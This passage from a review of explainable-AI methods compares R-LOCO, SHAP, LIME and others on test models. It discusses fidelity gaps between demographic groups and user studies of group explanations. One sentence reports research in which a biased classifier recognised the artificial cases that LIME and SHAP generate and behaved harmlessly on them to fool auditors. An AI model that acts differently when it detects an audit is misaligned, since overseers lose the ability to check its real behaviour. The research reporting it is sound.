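- a curved model with ten features, in which X10 decides whether the output is X1 + X2² + √|X3| or X4 + X5² + √|X6|;
- a model that adds two weighted products, in which X3 decides whether the first is X1·X2 or X4·X5, and X8 decides whether the second is X6·X7 or X9·X10.

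For each case with k active features, the researchers counted how many of them were among the k features that each method ranked highest, leaving out the switches. The table gives the share of active features found over 50 runs.

| Method | Two-regime model | Curved model | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO with the true groups | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| R-LOCO, clustering the raw features | 89% | 74% | 65% |
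| LOCO, all cases together | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| SHAP | 41% | 30% | 44% |

The number of clusters made little difference on the two-regime model, where R-LOCO found between 96 and 98 per cent of the active features with 2, 4, 8 or 20 K-means clusters. On the products, it found between 57 and 64 per cent with K-means clusters and 94 per cent with the true groups, so most of its errors there came from the clustering.

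The researchers also trained a decision tree to predict which cluster each case of the two-regime model belonged to. Its first split was at X6 = 0, the true border. When they clustered the raw features instead, the tree split first on X5, which the model never uses. All six features vary equally, so k-means is no more likely to separate the cases by X6 than by any other feature.

These results show that individual measures can lead to the right groups, but probably exaggerate R-LOCO's advantage. All three models switch abruptly between formulas, which suits a method that looks for regions, and the researchers were testing their own proposal. On the two-regime model, SHAP also scored about half of what exact Shapley values should achieve, hardly better than the 40 per cent expected from picking two of the five features at random. On the products, a random choice of four of the eight eligible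 features would find half of the active ones, so 67 per cent is a modest success. Amoukou and Brunel advise caution in applying the results to other kinds of model, where the true explanation is harder to determine.

### Results on real data

Nobody knows the true explanations for real data, so Amoukou and Brunel tested each method by masking features. They set the features it ranked highest to zero and measured how much the model's error grew. They then zeroed the lowest-ranked features, which should change the error little if the method is good. The black boxes were gradient-boosted trees. The comparison included a method that clusters SHAP values and averages them within each group, as SUBPLEX can, and FDT, which searches for regions where explanation methods agree, as GRANITE does.

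According to the charts, R-LOCO did best on a diabetes dataset, and clustering SHAP values was no better than plain SHAP. On the California dataset, R-LOCO did best for the three highest-ranked features and FDT was slightly ahead after that. R-LOCO was better at identifying unimportant features. The comparison covers only two datasets, and the test favours R-LOCO because both the test and R-LOCO measure how much the error grows without a feature. Zero may also be an unrealistic value for some features.

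The researchers conclude that SHAP values lack the information needed to find the groups. The two-regime example suggests a narrower explanation, that k-means cannot separate the groups even though their SHAP values differ. The SHAP value of X1 is three-quarters of X1's own value in the first regime and one-quarter in the second. Since X1 is negative as often as it is positive, its average attribution is zero in both regimes, as is every other feature's. With two clusters, k-means draws a flat boundary, and any flat boundary through zero splits each regime in half.

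The attributions still contain information about the regime, because an attribution above 0.25 for X1 can occur only in the first. Dropping the signs makes this information usable. The average size of X1's attribution is then 0.375 in the first regime and 0.125 in the second, and these values are reversed for X3. A boundary midway between the two regimes' averages would assign about 94 per cent of cases to the correct regime.

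### When the groups differ only in sign

Dropping the signs is no help if the sign is what separates the groups. Amoukou and Brunel give the example

f = X2 · sign(X1)

In a simple example, a model has two independent features, X1 and X2, each distributed symmetrically about zero. Its output is −X2 when X1 is negative and X2 otherwise. In a bank's model, X2 might be income, and a higher income would lower the scores of one group of applicants and raise those of another.

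If X1 is left out, the best prediction is 0, because the output is as likely to be X2 as −X2. The best prediction is also 0 if X2 is left out. Both squared increases are therefore X2², whatever the sign of X1. Two applicants with an income of 0.5, one from each group, have the same list, (0.25, 0.25), so no clustering method can separate them.

To repair this, the researchers propose adding the signed differences between the output and each prediction. Both differences equal f, so the longer list is

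(X2², X2², f, f)

They write it as (X2², X2², −X2, −X2) for the first group and (X2², X2², X2, X2) for the second, and conclude that a clustering algorithm can easily separate the two. For two applicants with the same income, the lists do differ. But the algorithm does not know that their incomes are the same:

| Applicant | X1 | X2 | Output f | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.5 | (0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0.5) |
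| Second group | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0.5) |

Since X2² equals f², the whole list depends only on f. When X2 is symmetric about zero, −X2 and X2 have the same distribution, so f has the same distribution in both groups. Every list is then equally likely to come from either group, and the repair fails. The repair would work if X2 were always positive, because f would then be negative in one group and positive in the other.

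SHAP fails for the same reason. It splits the output equally between the two features, so each gets f/2 and the list again depends only on f. GAM would also discard the sign of f.

The exact slopes do separate the groups, because the slope for X2 is −1 in every case in the first group and +1 in every case in the second. ExplainReduce can use this difference because it keeps whole formulas, and −X2 and X2 give different values everywhere except at zero.

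### What an individual explanation has to keep

A contribution such as f/2 combines a feature's value with the model's response to it, and the two can't be separated from the contribution alone. An output of 0.5 may come from an income of 0.5 where income counts in the applicant's favour, or from an income of −0.5 where income counts against her. To recover groups that the model treats differently, an analyst needs either the response, including its sign, or both the contribution and the feature's value.

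| What the analyst keeps for each case | Two-regime example, boundary between two groups | f = X2 · sign(X1) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP values | No separation | No separation |
| SHAP values without signs | About 94% correct | No separation |
| Squared increases in error | All correct | No separation |
| Squared increases and signed differences | All correct | No separation |
| Exact slopes | All correct | All correct |

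The analyst needs to keep the constant term of each local formula as well as the slopes. If a bank used one formula for everybody but took two points off the score of anyone with a short credit history, the slopes would be the same for all applicants and only the constant terms would differ.

The slopes also have to come from one side of the border. If a share p of a neighbourhood has X1 above zero, a linear fit gives X2 a slope of 2p − 1. A neighbourhood split equally between the two groups therefore gives a slope of 0, which hides X2 even though it determines the size of every score. In a smooth model, the gradient at a single point avoids this mixture. The gradient is no use for a random forest, because the forest's output is flat almost everywhere and jumps in between. The analyst then has to fit a formula over some neighbourhood and accept that cases near a border may end up in the wrong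 group.

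## Whether explanations are equally accurate for every group

Average fidelity can be high even when fidelity is much lower for one group of applicants. Suppose fidelity is 0.95 for the 90 per cent of applicants with long credit histories and 0.75 for the 10 per cent with short ones. The average is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.93, which is 0.18 higher than the fidelity for applicants with short histories.

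### Two ways to measure the gap

Two measures of this problem come from Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*. Let F be the average fidelity over all cases, F_j the average fidelity in group j, and G the number of groups. The first measure is the largest gap from the average:

Δ = max over j of (F − F_j)

The second is the mean gap between groups, taken over all pairs:

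Δ_group = 2 / (G(G − 1)) · Σ_{j<k} |F_j − F_k|

In the example, the first measure is 0.18 and the second is 0.20, but they can differ much more. With two groups, the first measure equals the difference in fidelity between the groups multiplied by the better-served group's share of the cases. If the 90 per cent had the fidelity of 0.75 instead, the first measure would be only 0.02, because the average would be close to the majority's own figure. The second measure would still be 0.20. With many groups, however, the second measure can understate how far one group falls behind. If four groups have a fidelity of 0.95 and a fifth has 0.75, only four of the ten pairs differ, and the mean gap is 0.08.

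A gap also matters to anyone who uses a surrogate to check a classifier for discrimination. Suppose a bank's classifier approves 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, while the surrogate approves 55 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women. The real difference is 20 points, but the surrogate shows 10. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the discrepancy always equals the difference between the groups in the surrogate's average error. Opposite errors within a group cancel out in this average, so a surrogate could misclassify many people and still show the right difference in approvals.

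### Gaps in LIME's explanations

Balagopalan and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each of four datasets, without giving either model the person's sex or race. They explained the models with LIME, SHAP and two global surrogates: a small decision tree and a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per feature. The table gives LIME's fidelity gaps in percentage points. Fidelity is the share of cases in which LIME's formula and the black box predict the same class.

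| Dataset | Prediction | Groups | Largest gap from average, logistic regression | Largest gap from average, neural network | Mean gap between groups, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Sex (2) | 0.8 | 6.9 | 20.6 |
| LSAC | Passing the bar exam | Race (5) | 2.0 | 21.4 | 12.2 |
| MIMIC | Death in intensive care | Sex (2) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | Re-offending | Race (2) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

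The gaps were larger for the neural networks, probably because LIME's linear formulas suit logistic regression better.

On the Adult data, the gap between the sexes was three times the largest gap from the average. By the relationship above, the group with more accurate explanations made up about a third of the cases, so men, who are the majority, had the less accurate explanations. The global surrogates also had no consistent bias against minorities. In 7 of the 16 combinations of dataset, black box and global surrogate, the largest group had the least accurate explanations.

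The 21.4-point figure depends partly on how the researchers trained the network. About 95 per cent of the law students in the LSAC data passed the bar exam, so they repeated the cases of students who failed until both outcomes were equally common. When the researchers trained on the original data, LIME's mean gap between racial groups fell from 12.2 to 2.9 points. A model that predicts a pass for almost everybody is easy to imitate, which may explain the fall.

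The researchers also simulated an admissions officer who decides with the help of the LSAC model and its explanations. They assumed that when the model is right, the officer decides correctly 92.8 per cent of the time with a good explanation and 90 per cent with a poor one. When the model is wrong, the figures are 65 and 68 per cent, because a poor explanation may make the officer suspicious. Larger fidelity gaps led to larger gaps in decision accuracy, but the effect was small. With the neural network, which is 88.8 per cent accurate, a 15-point difference in fidelity changes the officer's accuracy by about 0.3 points. The simulation is a weak guide to real admissions because the figures for good explanations come from a study of beer reviews and those for poor ones are the researchers' own estimates.

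### Why SHAP passes one test and fails another

SHAP's fidelity gaps were zero on every dataset. This was guaranteed, because the researchers scored each local explanation only on the case it explained, where Shapley values always add up to the prediction. SHAP's fidelity was therefore 100 per cent for every person, whatever features it named.

The guarantee no longer holds when an explanation leaves features out. The applicant with X6 = −0.3 in the two-regime example had Shapley values of 0.15, 0.075, 0.225, 0.2 and −0.35, which add up to her score of 0.3. If the bank shows her only the three largest in absolute value, they add up to 0.075. When Balagopalan and colleagues limited the number of features, gaps appeared for SHAP, and the gaps for both SHAP and LIME generally grew as the number of features fell. One likely reason is that a short list leaves out more for a group whose predictions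 depend on many small contributions.

Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, report a much worse result for SHAP. They tested six local methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on a logistic regression and a neural network for each of three datasets. They compared men and women in data on German credit and student performance, and two racial groups in COMPAS. This gave 36 combinations of method, model and dataset. They measured fidelity in two ways:

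- For logistic regression, they counted how many of the explanation's top five features were among the five with the largest coefficients.
- For both kinds of model, they added a little random noise to every feature outside the explanation's top five and measured how much the prediction changed. A large change suggests that the explanation missed something important.

They also compared the groups on stability, agreement between repeated runs and the number of features with an attribution above 0.01. At least one measure differed significantly between the groups in 20 of the 36 combinations (56 per cent). Disparities in fidelity were most common with SHAP, occurring in four of its nine tests.

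The two studies are compatible because one tests whether the attributions add up correctly and the other tests whether they rank the right features highest. The applicant's Shapley values pass the first test perfectly. But the three largest belong to X3, X4 and X6, so adding noise to the other features would change X1 and X2, and therefore her score.

However, some of the disparities that Dai and colleagues found may not be faults in the explanations. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. If most women in the data have incomes close to the average, income will rank low in their SHAP explanations even when its coefficient is large. The plain gradient ranks features by their coefficients for everyone, and it showed no disparity on the first measure. SHAP scored lower partly because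 it measures something other than the coefficients.

The noise test has a similar problem. In a logistic regression, a small change in a feature moves a probability of 0.5 almost three times as far as a probability of 0.9. A group with more borderline cases will therefore tend to score worse, even if every explanation ranks the features correctly. On the German credit data with logistic regression, five of the six methods had nearly the same level of significance on this test. This suggests a shared cause in the model or the data.

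The statistical evidence is also limited. Each test compared five averages per group, taken from five random splits of the same data, and the researchers report no correction for running 162 tests. At the usual 5 per cent level, about eight of them would be significant by chance, but 30 were, so some of the disparities are probably real, though the study can't show which. Eleven of the 30 concern the number of features in the explanation, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that such a difference can be correct if the model really uses more features for one group.

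### What makes explanations less accurate for one group

*Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) uses artificial data with known properties to find the causes of fidelity gaps. Each of 20,000 cases belongs to one of two groups and has two features, L and C. L tends to be higher in the advantaged group. The outcome is positive with a probability of 0.9 or 0.1, depending on whether a weighted sum of L and C is above a threshold. In the basic version, group membership affects the outcome only through L.

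The researchers trained logistic regressions and neural networks, with and without the group label, and explained the models' predictions with LIME. They then introduced one problem at a time. The table shows how the mean gap between groups changed for the neural network, in percentage points.

| Change to the data | Network without the group label | Network with the group label |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged group falls from 50% to 5% of the training data | 0.19 → 0.19 | 1.1 → up to 1.6 |
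| Training data covers 20% of the disadvantaged group's range of L instead of all of it | 0.18 → 0.84 | 0.18 → 4.46 |
| Effect of L differs strongly between groups instead of moderately | 3.70 → 27.63 | 1.47 → 5.92 |

A small sample did little harm by itself, because both groups followed the same rule and the network could learn it from either. Leaving part of a group's range out of the data did more harm, especially when group membership was an input to the network, which could then learn a separate, mistaken pattern for that group.

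The largest gaps arose when the same feature had opposite effects in the two groups. In the strongest version, the weight of L was 0.5 for the advantaged group and −1.5 for the disadvantaged group. Removing the group label made the gap much larger. L and C together largely identify a person's group, so a network without the label can still learn to treat the groups differently, probably through a sharply curved function that LIME's linear formula cannot fit.

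Leaving out a relevant feature also widened the gap. When C had a strong direct effect on the outcome, the gap was 0.09 points for a network that used C and 1.55 points for one that did not.

For logistic regression, the gap stayed below 0.6 points even when L had opposite effects in the two groups. LIME could imitate this model about equally well for both groups because the model was linear. But as the effects of L diverged, the model's accuracy differed more between the groups. Explanations can therefore be equally accurate for two groups even when the model's predictions are not.

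The researchers repeated the tests on the Adult data, treating men as the disadvantaged group because their incomes were harder for the models to predict. The results for diverging effects and omitted features differ from the simulation in important details, although the abstract describes them as consistent with it. The network's largest gap from the average fell from 2.5 to 2.2 points when the researchers removed gender and from 2.7 to 2.3 when they removed nationality, whereas leaving out the group label or C increased the gap in the corresponding simulations. When they trained only on men who worked under 20 hours a week, the gap between the sexes widened or narrowed depending on whether the network used gender. The simulation identifies problems that can cause unequal explanations, but an analyst with real data still has to find out which of them are present.

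### Attempts to close the gap

Balagopalan and colleagues tried changing the explanation method, the black box and the data.

They first refitted LIME with Just Train Twice, which fits a linear formula, finds the perturbed versions it misclassifies, and refits the formula with more weight on them. This does not require knowing which group anyone belongs to. It reduced the gaps for neural networks on three datasets but not on the recidivism data, and some gaps of 1 to 2 points remained.

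For the decision-tree surrogate, repeating cases from smaller groups until all groups were the same size had no consistent benefit. On the MIMIC data, it looked promising with the neural network but made the gap substantially larger with logistic regression. Balancing the groups in the black box's own training data also had mixed effects. LIME's largest gap on the LSAC data fell from 21.4 to 12.6 points for the neural network but rose from 2.0 to 5.9 for logistic regression.

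In another attempt, the researchers trained the black box to make positive predictions at similar rates for each group. On the LSAC data, this cut the tree's mean fidelity gap between groups from 7.4 to 0.8 points. But the gap rose from 5.8 to 7.0 points when they measured fidelity by AUROC, which shows how well the surrogate's scores rank the cases that the black box classes as positive above the rest. Another drawback was that, once the groups' rates of positive predictions were within about one point of each other, the black box predicted that more than 99 per cent of students would pass.

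Finally, they removed features that revealed a person's group. On the MIMIC data, they kept ten features from which it was hard to guess a patient's sex. The accuracy gaps of the global surrogates fell to between 0 and 0.6 points, but the AUROC gap for trees was still as high as 6.6 points. On the LSAC data, the remaining features contained so little information that every model gave all students the same prediction.

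None of these repairs worked in every case. A smaller gap is also not always an improvement, since it can come from making the explanations worse for everybody. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that it may be better to choose the surrogate with the highest fidelity for the worst-served group. They also recommend telling users about any gap that remains.

### Equal accuracy and equal treatment

A broader definition of fair explanations comes from Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications. Let E(X) be the explanation for a case, X_rel its relevant features and A the protected attribute, such as sex. Explanations are fair if, for any two groups a and b and any relevant features x,

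P(E(X) | X_rel = x, A = a) = P(E(X) | X_rel = x, A = b)

This condition requires that people who are alike in every relevant respect receive the same range of explanations, whatever their group. The survey treats differences in average explanation quality between groups as a partial test of it.

The definition can conflict with accuracy. Suppose X6 in the two-regime example records a protected attribute. Two applicants who differ only in X6 get scores from different formulas, so exact explanations must differ and will fail the definition. An explanation that gave X1 to X4 a weight of 1/2 for both applicants would pass, although it would be wrong for both and would hide the discrimination. Popoola and Sheppard want to detect models that reason differently about different groups, and their definition suits that purpose when the explanations are accurate. When the explanations are inaccurate,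 an auditor can't tell whether a difference comes from the model or from the explanation method.

The survey also claims that LIME and SHAP were less faithful and less stable for minority patients in a 2020 study by Begley and colleagues. Dai and colleagues instead describe that study as an extension of SHAP for explaining unfairness in a model, and they wrote in 2022 that little or no research had addressed group differences in explanation quality. The survey's claim therefore adds little to the evidence from the experiments of 2022 and 2024. Those experiments do not support a general rule that minorities receive worse explanations, since the majority often received the worst ones and small sample size alone had little effect.

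Popoola and Sheppard argue more convincingly that no audit based only on a model's outputs can certify that the model treats groups alike. They cite work by Slack and colleagues (2020), in which a biased classifier detected the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP generate and behaved harmlessly on them. An auditor would then receive explanations of behaviour that real applicants never encounter.

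### Groups and self-explaining models

A self-explaining model has perfect output fidelity for every group by design. As with SHAP's perfect score, this does not show whether the explanations are equally good for every group. The model's concepts can still be more accurate for some groups than for others. For example, a bank's model might score "steady employment" well for salaried staff but poorly for seasonal workers, whose payments arrive irregularly.

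An average error rate can hide differences in accuracy between groups. When training minimises that average, improving the concepts for a small group lowers it only slightly, so the training does little to encourage such improvements.

The formulas for fidelity gaps also work for concepts if F_j is the share of concept scores that are correct in group j. To calculate F_j, people have to label the concepts for enough cases in every group, and their labels must be equally reliable across groups.

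The disparity studies of 2022 and 2024 did not test SENNs, concept bottlenecks or prototype models, so they provide no direct evidence on whether concept accuracy differs between groups. Popoola and Sheppard judge that concept bottlenecks and simple scorecards can, by design, meet four of their five requirements for fair explanations and partly meet the fifth. They base this judgement on how the models work, not on measurements of concept accuracy in different groups. A concept score can carry information beyond what its label describes, so the same score might reflect different facts in different groups. Rudin's rule list avoids learned concepts, but its explanations would still be worse for any group whose court records contained more errors.

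## Whether group explanations help people understand a model

A group explanation can be correct without helping the loan officer who reads it. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to show it to people, ask them about the model and check their answers. Researchers have tested local explanations this way since 2016, and the results give a baseline for judging group explanations.

### What people can learn from a few local explanations

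LIME's developers tested whether people with no training in machine learning could tell a good classifier from a bad one. The bad one was the newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting". To make the good one, they removed many such words from the data and trained another classifier of the same kind. They then tested both on websites about atheism and Christianity.

| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup posts | Accuracy on websites |
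|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Someone who looked only at accuracy on newsgroup posts would choose the wrong classifier. The researchers recruited 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, for each of four versions of the test. Each worker saw both classifiers' explanations of six documents, with six words per explanation, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. Workers chose well in every version. They did much better when SP-LIME selected the documents than when the documents were selected at random, and better with LIME than with a simpler method that removes words until the prediction changes.

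In another experiment, workers repaired the original classifier. Ten workers each read explanations of ten documents and marked words for deletion. The researchers retrained the classifier for each worker, showed each new version to five more workers, and repeated the process once, ending with 250 classifiers. The three rounds took about 11 minutes in total and made the classifier much more accurate on the websites. With SP-LIME, workers deleted an average of 200 words over the three rounds, out of at most 300 they saw.

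The researchers also trained a classifier to recognise wolves by the snow in the background. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible reason for its predictions. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The same students answered both times, so being asked twice may account for part of the change.

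These are strong results for local explanations, but the model's flaws were the same in every case. The word "posting" counted towards atheism in any document, so a few examples were enough to expose the flaw. The experiments did not test whether people would notice a model using different features for different groups.

### Data scientists comparing groups

Chan and colleagues demonstrated SUBPLEX on three tasks, using a neural network trained on 6,600 credit applicants with 37 features each. An expert looked for patterns, then retrained the model without its most useful features, and finally added columns of random numbers to the data. The random columns had low attributions in groups where the model relied clearly on a few features, and relatively high attributions in groups without a clear pattern.

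He concluded that these applicants were unusual and too few to influence the training much. He considered generating artificial applicants like them, and warned colleagues to be careful when using the model for niche decisions. A single ranking of features for all applicants would not have shown whose decisions the random numbers might affect. But his conclusion was a guess from the charts, and the explanation method could also have produced the high attributions by mistake.

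The researchers then interviewed five data scientists with three months to five years of experience building models. Each spent an hour exploring the tool and discussing it. They kept comparing features across groups, and noticed surprisingly high attributions for features that the developers had scrambled. They suspected that the model was overfitted, meaning that it had learned noise in its training data, or that the data leaked information about the answer. They also suspected that the explanation method was at fault.

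Nobody checked which of these suspicions was right. The interviews show that comparing groups prompts people to ask good questions, but not that it helps them find the answers. The study also did not compare participants with people who used ordinary local explanations. Chan and colleagues say they wanted general impressions and were not measuring how well people did a task.

Most of the five distrusted the two-dimensional map of cases. One asked what the positions of the points meant, and some looked for axes that did not exist. But all five agreed that it was hard to examine and remember every feature of every group without the map.

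For the 2022 journal version of their paper, Yuan, Chan and colleagues demonstrated their tool to eight data scientists at a commercial bank, one of whom had helped design it. All eight liked its interactivity, and seven preferred a tool that worked inside their programming environment. Some wanted to examine groups defined by age, race or gender, which clustering by attribution may not produce. The researchers suggested following up with a controlled study that compares group explanations with individual ones.

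### Reading a bar chart or a set of rules

*Global Explanations of Neural Networks* tested whether people could use GAM's explanation to identify unimportant features. The researchers trained a network to make credit decisions from seven useful features and three columns of random numbers, and removed the features' names. They showed 55 Mechanical Turk workers GAM's explanation as a bar chart and asked them to remove the three least important features. In 94 per cent of cases, workers chose the random columns.

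This shows that GAM gave the random columns the shortest bars and that people can find the shortest bars in a chart. Workers could do this without knowing what a group was, and any method that ranked the ten features correctly would probably have done as well. The researchers also asked 55 credit-modelling practitioners whether GAM or SP-LIME gave them a more intuitive way to improve the model. The answers split almost equally between GAM, SP-LIME and no preference, so this is no reason to prefer group explanations. The researchers acknowledge that both samples were fairly small.

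Lakkaraju and colleagues asked harder questions about MUSE's nested rules for the neural network that predicts depression. One was whether the explanation guaranteed that a 65-year-old woman would count as healthy and, if not, what else would have to be true. The researchers randomly assigned 33 participants to one of three formats and asked each of them five questions. Another 11 participants saw versions of MUSE's rules whose groups matched the question, such as smokers who do not exercise.

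| Format | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 94.5% | 160 seconds |
| Unordered rules without groups | 89.2% | 231 seconds |
| Ordered list of rules | 83.7% | 369 seconds |
| MUSE with groups matched to the question | 98.3% | 78 seconds |

The differences in accuracy are small. If 11 people used each format, MUSE's lead over the other unordered rules comes to about three answers out of 55. The savings in time are larger, and they support the claim that rules arranged by group are easier for people to use.

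However, the researchers marked an answer correct if it agreed with the rules, even if the network's prediction was different. When MUSE's rules had ten conditions on average, they disagreed with this network on about one patient in five. A doctor could therefore answer every question correctly and still be wrong about what the network predicts for many of her patients.

Lakkaraju and colleagues had planned the same test for LIME. They dropped it after a few trial participants found the questions almost impossible to answer, because LIME does not show which cases each formula covers. Instead, they asked 12 people which explanation they would rather use for such questions, and all 12 chose MUSE. This is a fair criticism of LIME for questions about groups, but these were also exactly the kind of questions that people can answer using MUSE's rules.

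### Equi-explanation maps

*Equi-explanation Maps* (Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan, 2022) divides the cases into regions where local explanations are nearly the same, and gives each region a list of weights. Each region consists of one or more boxes, and a box is defined by a range of values for each feature.

Their algorithm, E-Map, starts with one box that covers all the cases of interest. It computes a local explanation at every corner of the box and adds up the squared differences between them:

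σ = Σ_{i,j} Σ_m (p_im − p_jm)²

Here p_im is the weight of feature m at corner i. If σ exceeds a limit ε, E-Map cuts the box in half along the feature whose low and high ends differ most in their explanations. It repeats this for each half, then merges boxes with similar explanations. A region's weights are the average over its boxes, with larger boxes counting for more.

Suppose a box covers a range of ages and cholesterol levels. The weights for age and cholesterol are 0.8 and 0.2 at both lower-age corners, and 0.3 and 0.7 at both higher-age corners. The squared differences between each lower-age corner and each higher-age corner add up to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. There are four such pairs, so σ is 2 if each pair counts once. With ε at 0.6, E-Map splits the box by age. Splitting by cholesterol would not help, because the average weights are the same at both ends of the cholesterol range.

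For each corner, E-Map finds the nearest point where the classifier changes its decision and fits a linear formula there. Chowdhury and colleagues expect this to approximate LIME's explanation with less random variation. But a box whose corners agree can still contain cases in the middle that the model treats differently. The number of corners doubles with each added feature, so a box with 20 features has more than a million.

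One of their maps explains a classifier of heart disease with three features: age, cholesterol and the result of a resting electrocardiogram (ECG), coded from 0 to 2. It has four regions, two of which are single boxes:

| Age | Cholesterol | ECG code | Weight of age | Weight of cholesterol | Weight of ECG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29–44 | 285–364 | 0–2 | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| 63–77 | 126–284 | 0–1 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

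Each of the other two regions contains three boxes, so a reader needs 18 numbers to find out who belongs to one region. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that the maps suit models with few features.

To compare the maps with MUSE, they recruited ten students who had taken a course in machine learning. The students saw both formats, for classifiers of heart disease and divorce, and answered two kinds of question:

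- When students predicted the classifier's decision on a single case, accuracy was 8.5 per cent higher with MUSE. The researchers checked these answers against the classifier itself.
- When students named the main features for a group, such as people over 30, accuracy was 46 per cent higher with the maps. The researchers checked these answers against LIME's explanations of cases in the group.

The evidence does not fully support the researchers' conclusion that the maps are clearly better for finding out which features matter in a region. A map shows the weight of every feature in each region, while MUSE's rules contain no weights, so the question about groups was much easier to answer from a map. The marking also favoured the maps, because answers were checked against LIME's explanations, which the maps are meant to approximate. If LIME named the wrong features, as it can in the two-regime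 example, a student who had understood the model correctly would have lost marks.

All ten students thought the maps would stay more compact as the number of features grew, and seven found them more informative, but only three found them easier to understand.

### Explaining similar cases in the same way

Warren, Keane and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI*, tested a simpler kind of group explanation in a controlled study with many more participants than the tests of MUSE and the maps. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would reverse a decision, such as "if Mary had worked 50 hours a week instead of 40, she would have earned over $50,000". Using the same target value, such as 50 hours, for several similar cases might make the pattern they share easier to see. The researchers developed this approach after dairy farmers trying out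 a model that predicts disease in cows said they often saw several similar cows with the same prediction.

The method takes five similar cases and generates a separate counterfactual for each. It identifies the features that change most often across these counterfactuals, then tries values for those features taken from cases with the opposite outcome. It keeps the values that reverse the decision for as many of the five cases as possible.

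The study had 207 participants and used census data on income. In a training phase, participants guessed the outcomes for 40 people and then saw the model's predictions with explanations. One set of participants saw a different target for each person, another saw shared targets, and a third also got a hint that the person belonged to a related group. All then predicted the outcomes for 40 new people without help. Warren and colleagues report "modest but definite improvements" in understanding from the group explanations.

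This is better evidence than a preference survey, because participants had to apply what they had learned to new cases. Part of the benefit may come from weaknesses in the individual explanations. In the paper's illustration, the individual explanation gives 62 hours of work as Mary's target, although 50 would be enough. Individual explanations that always gave the smallest sufficient change might have been easier to learn from. In addition, the main measure covered single cases, so a participant could do well without being able to say how the model treats any group.

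### Recent studies of local and global explanations

Studies from 2025 and 2026 offer indirect evidence about group explanations. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports mixed results from user studies that added global explanations to local ones. In some studies, global explanations improved understanding or stopped people from trusting the model too much, but in others they only created more work. The favourable results came from tasks such as predicting re-offending, where people can't easily check a prediction themselves. The studies that found no benefit used text, which people could read and judge for themselves. Credit decisions are more like predicting re-offending, so a wider view of the model may be worth the extra reading.

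In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under the European Union's data protection law, experts found global SHAP charts of a credit model misleading and of little use. They wanted explanations to refer to the customer's own case. A group explanation could partly meet this objection if it showed an applicant which group she belonged to and why.

Other study designs cannot separate the effects of local and global explanations. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) describes an experiment with 196 people in which one group saw only accuracy figures and the other also saw a display that combined local and global explanations. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) gave 20 novices and experts both kinds of explanation, either in sequence or together, and measured usability and satisfaction.

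### Checking claims about a group against the model

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, did check what people concluded about groups. They studied algorithms that cluster a model's errors, so that a person can look at a cluster and describe what the images have in common. The result is a claim such as "the model misses stop signs in snow". The researchers counted a claim as correct if

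(accuracy on all images of the object) − (accuracy on images in the group) > τ

where τ is a chosen threshold. If the model detects 70 per cent of all stop signs but only 33 per cent of those in snow, the gap is 37 points, and the claim is correct for a threshold of 20.

Fifteen participants looked at clusters from two algorithms and at random samples of errors, and wrote 180 claims. To test each claim, the researchers used software that ranks images by how well they match a description, and picked out up to 40 that actually matched. They then compared the model's accuracy on these images with its accuracy on 100 typical images of the same object.

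Participants were more likely to make correct claims when they saw clusters from either algorithm than when they saw random errors. But claims that fitted more of the images in a cluster were not significantly more likely to be correct. For example, a cluster of twenty missed stop signs in snow might suggest that the model fails in snow, even if it detected 980 others in snow. Participants also often described the same cluster differently. A data scientist who labels a SUBPLEX cluster "applicants with short credit histories" could likewise draw a false conclusion about the model from a label that fits the cluster, and another data scientist might label the same cluster differently.

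Johnson and colleagues tested claims about where a model fails, and claims about which features it uses could be tested in a similar way. After reading a group explanation of the two-regime model, a participant might claim that raising X3 helps applicants with short histories. Researchers could raise X3 for a sample of those applicants, run the model again and find that no score had changed, which would show that the claim was wrong. The studies of GAM, MUSE and equi-explanation maps did not test participants' claims about groups in this way.
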